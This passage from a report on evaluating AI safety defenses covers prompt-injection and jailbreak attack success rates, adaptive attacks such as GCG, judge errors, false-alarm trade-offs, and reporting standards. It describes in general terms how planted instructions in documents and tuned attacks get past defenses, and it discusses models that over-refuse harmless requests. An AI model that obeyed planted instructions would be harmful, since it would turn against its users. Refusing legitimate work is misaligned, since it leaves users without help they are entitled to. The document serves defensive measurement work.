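| Attacker's task under tailored GCG, seven language tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Attacker's task under tailored GCG, exam questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The developers had reported GCG scores of 0.04 for StruQ and zero for SecAlign, measured mostly with a single planted instruction to print one fixed phrase. SecAlign still gave real protection on the language tasks, but it reduced the model's usefulness by about a quarter on both benchmarks. The GCG results come from only 50 and 25 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

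A third defense had the opposite result. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini to give some instructions priority over others. The model remained useful, scoring 0.71 and 0.73 on users' tasks, but a simple handwritten attack scored 0.68 and 0.75, so the model did the attacker's tasks about as well. Jia and colleagues had no version without this training for comparison, so their test doesn't show how much the training helped.

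Usefulness under attack is a separate question, because stopping an attack doesn't always save the user's task. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document that contains a planted instruction, and a detector blocks the document. The instruction fails, but the user gets no summary. That is much better than a leaked file, but an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the user's work has succeeded.

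Scoring errors can overstate or understate how much a defense reduces usefulness. An overly strict rule overstates the loss, as with the AgentDojo task that failed an agent for sending one extra message. Faulty scores can also overstate it. In Geng and colleagues' results for their adaptive attack, usefulness is exactly zero on all six sets of long texts, whatever the defense. On one of those sets, a newer version of SecAlign had scored 47% without an attack, and the attack succeeded only 2% of the time. Such an unsuccessful attack is unlikely to have ruined every answer, so the scores are probably missing or wrong. The zeros lower this defense's average usefulness under attack to 45%. On the other seven sets it averaged 83%, slightly more than without an attack.

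A lenient score has the opposite effect, as the weak opponent did for StruQ and SecAlign. Running the complete test with no attack helps find some of these errors. In Geng and colleagues' study, the judge marked about 1% of attack-free cases as successful attacks, because some users' tasks resembled the attacker's.

### Combining refusals and answers in one score

On December 1, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that scores both kinds of error. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the first. The index draws on four public evaluations and one of the firm's own, which tests whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques.

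Two very different models can get the same combined score. As a made-up example, suppose refusals count twice as much as answers.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Refusals count double | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 70% | 89.3 | 84.5 |
| Model B | 90% | 88% | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 66.7 | 50.0 |

Model A gives harmful answers a tenth as often as model B but refuses two and a half times as many legitimate users. Their tied scores depend entirely on the weights. A weighted average also gives the useless third system two-thirds of the maximum score, while a harmonic mean, as used in F1, would give it zero.

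The weight on refusals is easier to defend here because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out areas where the right response depends on judgment or context, such as bias, manipulation and data privacy, so a high score is little evidence of safety in those areas. The index tests commercial models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. That is realistic for an attacker who can download a model, but a company that adds its own filter would get different results.

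How evaluators score refusals can also change how capable a model appears. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself, and at or near the top when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the ones it refused. Its standing fell significantly when evaluators scored refusals as failures. Counting only the questions Fable 5 answered hides how much the safeguards reduce performance. Including Opus 4.8's answers measures what a customer gets if the product passes refused questions to that model. Scoring refusals as failures is right for a customer who would get no answer.

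### How many false alarms a harm justifies

Even a precision of 0.9%, or about 105 false alarms for each attack caught, can be the right choice if a missed attack could help someone kill thousands of people and a false alarm only makes a student spend a minute rewording a request. Anthropic made this kind of trade-off when it set Fable 5's classifiers to block some tasks that were probably harmless.

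Stating the two costs turns this argument into a calculation. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs A, the expected cost per request is

π(1 − R)M + (1 − π)FA.

The best threshold is the one that makes this smallest. Suppose the detector from the earlier example also has a stricter setting, which catches only 70% of attacks but flags only 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, 100 of them attacks, the results would be:

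| Setting | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs $500 | Cost if a miss costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100 | 0 | $50,000 | $5,000,000 |
| 70% recall, 0.1% false positives | 30 | 1,000 | $17,000 | $1,502,000 |
| 95% recall, 1% false positives | 5 | 9,999 | $22,500 | $270,000 |

The more sensitive setting prevents 25 more attacks but raises about 9,000 more false alarms. At $2 per false alarm in this example, it is worth using if a missed attack costs more than about $720, or 360 times as much as a false alarm. F1 doesn't include either cost, so it can't be used to decide which setting is better.

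The best setting also depends on what happens after an alarm. The sensitive setting flags only about 1% of all traffic, so it may be practical to run a slower, more accurate second check on the flagged requests. If that check quickly clears most of the harmless ones, false alarms do far less harm and the first detector can be more sensitive.

The calculation has limits. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a rare catastrophe, though it is often enough to know that a miss is far more than 360 times as bad as a false alarm. The formula also treats every request as separate, although attackers can retry. Finally, the harm from false alarms may not rise steadily, because frequent false alarms can lead operators to abandon a detector altogether, as Jia and colleagues point out.

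A developer that blocks too little may harm strangers, while one that blocks too much usually burdens mainly its own customers. Two developers with identical detectors can therefore reasonably choose different thresholds, and their defense success rates would not show which choice served the public better.

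## What a report should state

A reader who knows how testers scored a defense can often adjust the rate, or at least tell which claims it supports. Reviews suggest that published work usually omits much of this information.

### How common the problems are

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers that used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware, looking for ten common mistakes. The papers had appeared at the four leading security conferences over the previous decade, and each contained at least three of the mistakes. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem. In 73%, the system learned from information it would not have had in practice. More than half had an unsuitable threat model or performance measure, at least in part. The papers discussed only 22% of the mistakes found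 in them.

Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples, not at random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. They also surveyed 135 of the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the problems.

One of the team's experiments shows how much the choice of cases can matter. An Android malware detector caught 96.4% of malicious apps when those came from Chinese app stores and the harmless ones came from Google Play. When both kinds came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%. The detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden the problem.

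A later study, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), checked 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half of the papers studied the security of the models themselves. Every paper had at least one of nine problems, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems found. Eight papers relied entirely on unvalidated labels produced by a language model, and six more relied on them in part.

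The most common problem, failing to identify the exact model, affected 53 papers throughout, and none of them mentioned it. To show why this matters, Evertz and colleagues made 1,000 attack attempts against each of several versions of OpenAI's models. The attack success rate was 4.6% for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% for another. A paper that named the model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported a defense success rate of 95% or 84%, depending on the version.

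None of the nine problems concerns adaptive attacks or the number of attempts. The closest count of adaptive testing comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model during training. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. This count conflicts with the claim in the paper's introduction that such tests almost never happen. The share of papers that tested well may be lower than 58%, since an adaptive test can be too weak, as many were for image classifiers.

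Safety benchmarks have similar gaps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, 89% used fixed data, and 68% tested only single exchanges with a model. Only 36 distinguished levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The team coded the papers by hand and describes the counts as indicative.

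Nobody seems to have counted how many jailbreak and prompt-injection papers test adaptively, state the attempts per goal, or measure their judge's errors. Nasr and colleagues say that most jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses aren't tested against strong adaptive attacks, and Jia and colleagues cite four whose developers ran no adaptive test, but neither team gives a percentage.

### A reporting table

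The following table lists the choices that can change a reported rate. It draws on the four parts of an estimand that Chouldechova and colleagues identified, the recommendations of Nguyen and colleagues, and the cases in earlier sections.

| Choice | What to disclose | What a reader can then do |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Exact version, settings, and which safeguards were on | Check that the rate applies to the product in use |
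| Threat model | The attacker's goals, knowledge, access, feedback and budget | Decide whether the rate covers the attackers of concern |
| Attack set and adaptation | Each attack's own rate, where it came from, and whether testers tuned it to this defense | Use the strongest attack, or the share of goals that any attack achieved, instead of an average |
| Attempts and budget | Attempts per goal, the stopping rule, and the result of every attempt | Calculate the rate for a different number of attempts |
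| Judge | Recall and false positive rate on responses from this test, with the number of labels and how testers sampled them | Correct the rate for the judge's errors |
| Success bar | The exact cutoff, the votes required, and the number of responses at each score | Recalculate the rate under a higher or lower bar |
| Denominator and exclusions | Planned cases, crashes, empty responses, attacks that never reached the model, and deleted items | Recalculate the rate with those cases in or out |
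| False alarms | Share of harmless requests blocked, by type, and usefulness with no attack | Estimate precision at a realistic base rate, and the cost to users |
| Uncertainty | Number of separate goals, repeats of each, and the interval with its method | See how high the true rate could be |
| Baselines | The same attacks with the defense off, plain requests with equal attempts, and the score of a trivial rule | Separate the defense's effect from that of the model or the scoring |

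Most rows allow a calculation, but the threat model and adaptation rows don't. If the attacks were weak, no formula can recover what strong ones would have achieved, so a reader can only narrow the claim to the attacks tested.

**Versions of one attack.** Many attacks have settings, and testers often report one combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran 36 versions of a single attack on 100 harmful requests. Against the open model Llama 3.1 8B, the best version succeeded on 17% of requests and the average version on 2.7%, but at least one version succeeded on 43%. The defense success rate could therefore be 97%, 83% or 57%. They recommend reporting all of these figures, together with a measure of how unusual the best version is:

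variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

The measure is 0.84 here, on a scale where 0 means every version does equally well and values near 1 mean only one works. Part of the gap between 17% and 43% may come from making 36 attempts instead of one, so testers should also repeat the best version 36 times.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of judges for Chinese-language safety tests, proposes a minimum list of what to report about a judge. The list includes recall on unsafe responses, precision, and the false positive rate on safe responses to risky questions. The questions need to be risky because a judge that rarely flags answers about cooking may still flag many safe answers about chemistry. The list also covers how testers treated disputed verdicts, how often they could turn the judge's output into a usable label, and how errors vary with the type of harm and the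 way the request was disguised.

**Weighting by use.** The mix of requests in a test rarely matches the mix a product receives. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate for each type of request by that type's share of real traffic. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests, which made up an estimated 0.05% of real queries, and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up an estimated 5.9%. Multiplying gives about one failure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper's table implies about one in 800 for sexual content, which does not follow from its inputs.) This weighting suits harm from ordinary use, but a determined attacker can pick the weakest category however rare it normally is.

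**Intervals near zero.** The usual formula for a margin of error fails when no attack succeeds, because it gives zero plus or minus zero. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, uses the Wilson interval instead, which works better for rates near 0% or 100%. For zero successes in n independent attempts, its upper end is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

For 720 attempts, the Wilson upper bound is 0.53%, compared with about 0.4% under the rule in the section on attempts. Both are legitimate, since the Wilson interval is two-sided and the earlier bound is one-sided, but a report should name the method it uses.

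Researchers outside anomaly detection also need no-skill baselines. R-Judge tests whether models recognize unsafe behavior by AI agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that a rule labeling every case unsafe outscored five of the models tested on it. The paper recommends publishing the full counts of right and wrong labels. It also recommends not relying on F1 alone when correctly clearing safe cases matters, because F1 gives no credit for clearing them.

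### A zero written out in full

Suppose a developer reports "0% attack success" for an assistant that reads web pages. With invented numbers, a complete statement might read:

> In November 2026, two outside testers attacked version 3.1 of the assistant with its production filter on. They could plant text in web pages, knew how the filter worked, and saw the result of each attempt. They spent two weeks designing attacks against this version, then made 50 attempts at each of 100 goals. An attempt counted as a success if the assistant completed the attacker's task. The judge counted none of the 5,000 attempts as a success. People read 600 randomly chosen transcripts and found no successes that the judge had missed. For 12 goals, the assistant never opened the page with the planted text. With the filter off, the same testers achieved 31 of the 100 goals. The filter stopped 14 of 1,000 harmless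 tasks.

Only 88 goals tested the assistant's resistance to planted text. If those goals are typical and the judge missed no successful attacks, this kind of attacker could achieve at most about 3.3% of similar goals within 50 attempts, at 95% confidence.

The condition about the judge is the weak point. Even if a check of 600 transcripts finds no missed successes, there could still be up to about 23 among the 5,000, each for a different goal. The developer would learn more by checking the judge than by running another 5,000 attempts. The test software could record whether the forbidden action took place, such as whether the file left the computer, or people could read more transcripts.

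The statement also includes a result in the developer's favor that the zero left out. The same testers achieved 31 goals without the filter, so the filter did make a difference. A zero alone would not show this, because the model might already have been resistant without the filter.

### Official and voluntary standards

Existing standards cover parts of the table, but the official guidance on benchmark testing mostly stops short of adaptive attacks.

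NIST, the US standards agency, released the first public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2) on January 30, 2026. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and applies to both language models and AI agents. Because it addresses automated benchmarks, it does not cover tests in which a team of people tries to break a particular defense. NIST expects to write further voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

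A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming, including automated tests of whether a model refuses. It also excludes the interpretation of results and, for the most part, tests of agents, for which it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other guides. It gives evaluators no guidance on how many attempts to allow an attacker.

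AI 800-3, also from NIST, deals with the uncertainty row. It recommends statistical models that in many cases measure a score's uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. Its examples come from 22 language models on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, not from attacks. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a draft called AI 200-2 gives organizations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations instead of giving everyone the same test. That flexibility helps a company with an unusual product, but makes two companies' rates less likely to be comparable.

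The UK AI Security Institute's guidance on misuse safeguards, first published in February 2025, is more relevant. It recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand, gather evidence that the safeguards do so, and plan to reassess them after release. It is also voluntary. The first recommendation corresponds to the threat model row, which a list of benchmark settings would omit.

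STREAM is a voluntary reporting standard from 2025 for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Those tests measure what a model can do, whereas a defense success rate measures how often safeguards stop attackers from using those capabilities. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) classify STREAM as covering only part of what an evaluation report needs.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more legal weight. Signing it is voluntary, but it helps companies meet binding duties in the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, covering the model's evaluations and safeguards, and publish a summary where the risks make that necessary. The AI Office may therefore see details that are never published.

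### What system cards disclose

Among the system cards discussed earlier, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 covers the threat model and attempts rows, and gives a baseline by reporting results with and without safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is less consistent. Its adaptive jailbreak test covers the attempts row but left out the production safeguards, so it doesn't give a rate for the product people use. OpenAI's own test of planted instructions reports an average over queries rather than a share of goals. Google's older Gemini 3 card, as VentureBeat described it, gave no absolute rates by type of task, so readers have no such rates to correct.

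Even partial disclosure helps when results conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI reported different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but both gave the number of attacks, so readers could see that the rates came from different tests.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Testers already have the information for much of the table, which partly answers the objection that reporting it takes too many resources. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal point out that anyone who reports the best version of an attack must have run the others. Labeling responses is substantial but manageable work, since 500 responses at two minutes each take about 17 hours. Adaptive attacks require the most resources, but a small team can limit its claim to the attacks it was able to run.

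Filling in forms also takes work. Reuel and colleagues observe that earlier documentation schemes, which asked evaluators to complete new checklists by hand, did not catch on widely. Their own system collects details automatically from published sources, which removes the extra work but can't recover what nobody published. Among about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. None of the results for agent tests included the plan or the limits on the agent.

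None of the rows requires the text of an attack, and an attacker gains little from learning the judge's recall or the number of crashed runs. Maple and colleagues describe the attacks in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark only in general terms, to prevent people from copying them or tuning models to the test, but keep complete internal records of each attack's origin, settings, code and validation.

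The objection is stronger for some details than for others. A breakdown by type of harm can show an attacker where a model is weakest, and a precise description of a filter can suggest ways around it. Developers can reasonably withhold such details until they have fixed the problem. But secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the result, so an independent reviewer should see the full record in the meantime.

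A reporting standard can turn into a box-ticking exercise even though it has no score to beat. Developers tune systems to whatever a standard measures, as AutoAttack showed for image classifiers. Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades or pass marks, but their completeness score records only whether a field has an entry, not the quality of the work behind it. JBShield's developers could truthfully have answered yes to a question about adaptive testing, although their adaptive attack was too weak. The table therefore calls for the attacks, budget and results, which are harder to satisfy with a token effort.

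Officials and buyers have little time, so a page of qualifications may be less useful to them than one imperfect number. All the policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways. The team therefore offers two views of the same record, a plain-language summary and a detailed version for researchers.

A headline can also include the most important conditions in one sentence. For the invented assistant, it could be "Two expert testers achieved none of 100 goals in 50 attempts each, but an imperfect judge may have missed some successes." Readers are much less likely to mistake this for a guarantee than "0% attack success".

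### Which remedies have changed practice

Warnings alone seem to have had little effect. The security papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed discussed 22% of their problems, and the later language-model papers discussed 15.7%. These figures show no sign of improvement, though they don't prove that reporting got worse, because the two studies used different lists of problems.

Preregistration means publishing the plan before running the test. Testers can't list adaptive attacks in advance, because those depend on how the defense responds, but they can fix the budget, the stopping rule, the threshold for success and the grounds for excluding a case. This would stop them from choosing whichever combination gives the best rate. There is little evidence that evaluators do this. In Reuel and colleagues' collection of 635 benchmarks, the field for a preregistration link was empty for every one,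 but this is weak evidence because the field appears to be new.

Released logs let other people apply a different judge or success bar to the same responses. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that judges can only be compared fairly on the same responses, but the original account of their experiments doesn't fully specify which responses each judge received. Some of the differences between judges may therefore come from the selection of responses. Logs of harmful material can be published with precautions. *Who Judges the Judges?* released its prompts, responses and judge verdicts, and allowed only designated safety reviewers to inspect the material during the study.

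Sharing code is already common in some areas. About 80% of the backdoor-defense papers reviewed by Abad and colleagues provided it, which let the team rerun a selection of the defenses. Logs are still needed when code is shared, since a commercial model may have changed or disappeared by the time someone reruns the test.

Re-testing by outsiders has the best record of changing what developers do. Within about two years of the first re-tests of image-classifier defenses, nearly all new papers included an adaptive attack, though often a weak one. The timing doesn't prove that the re-tests caused the change.

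Re-testing can support a defense as well as undermine it. Progent's developers reported that it cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues re-tested it on a small open model that the developers hadn't tried, and found that it cut successful attacks only about sixfold. That protection is weaker than first reported but still substantial, and a buyer can learn more from both results than from either one alone.

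Such second opinions are rare. In Reuel and colleagues' collection of AI evaluations of all kinds, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Chance or different settings may explain some of those differences, but readers often can't tell when the settings aren't reported.

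Confidential annexes, such as the full reports that go to the EU's AI Office, could let a qualified reader check attacks that are too dangerous to publish. The public can't easily judge their effect, because it can't compare what developers measured before and after the requirement. A regulator could help, without revealing any attack, by publishing how many reports included adaptive tests, how many measured the judge's errors, and how often its own checks changed the reported rate.
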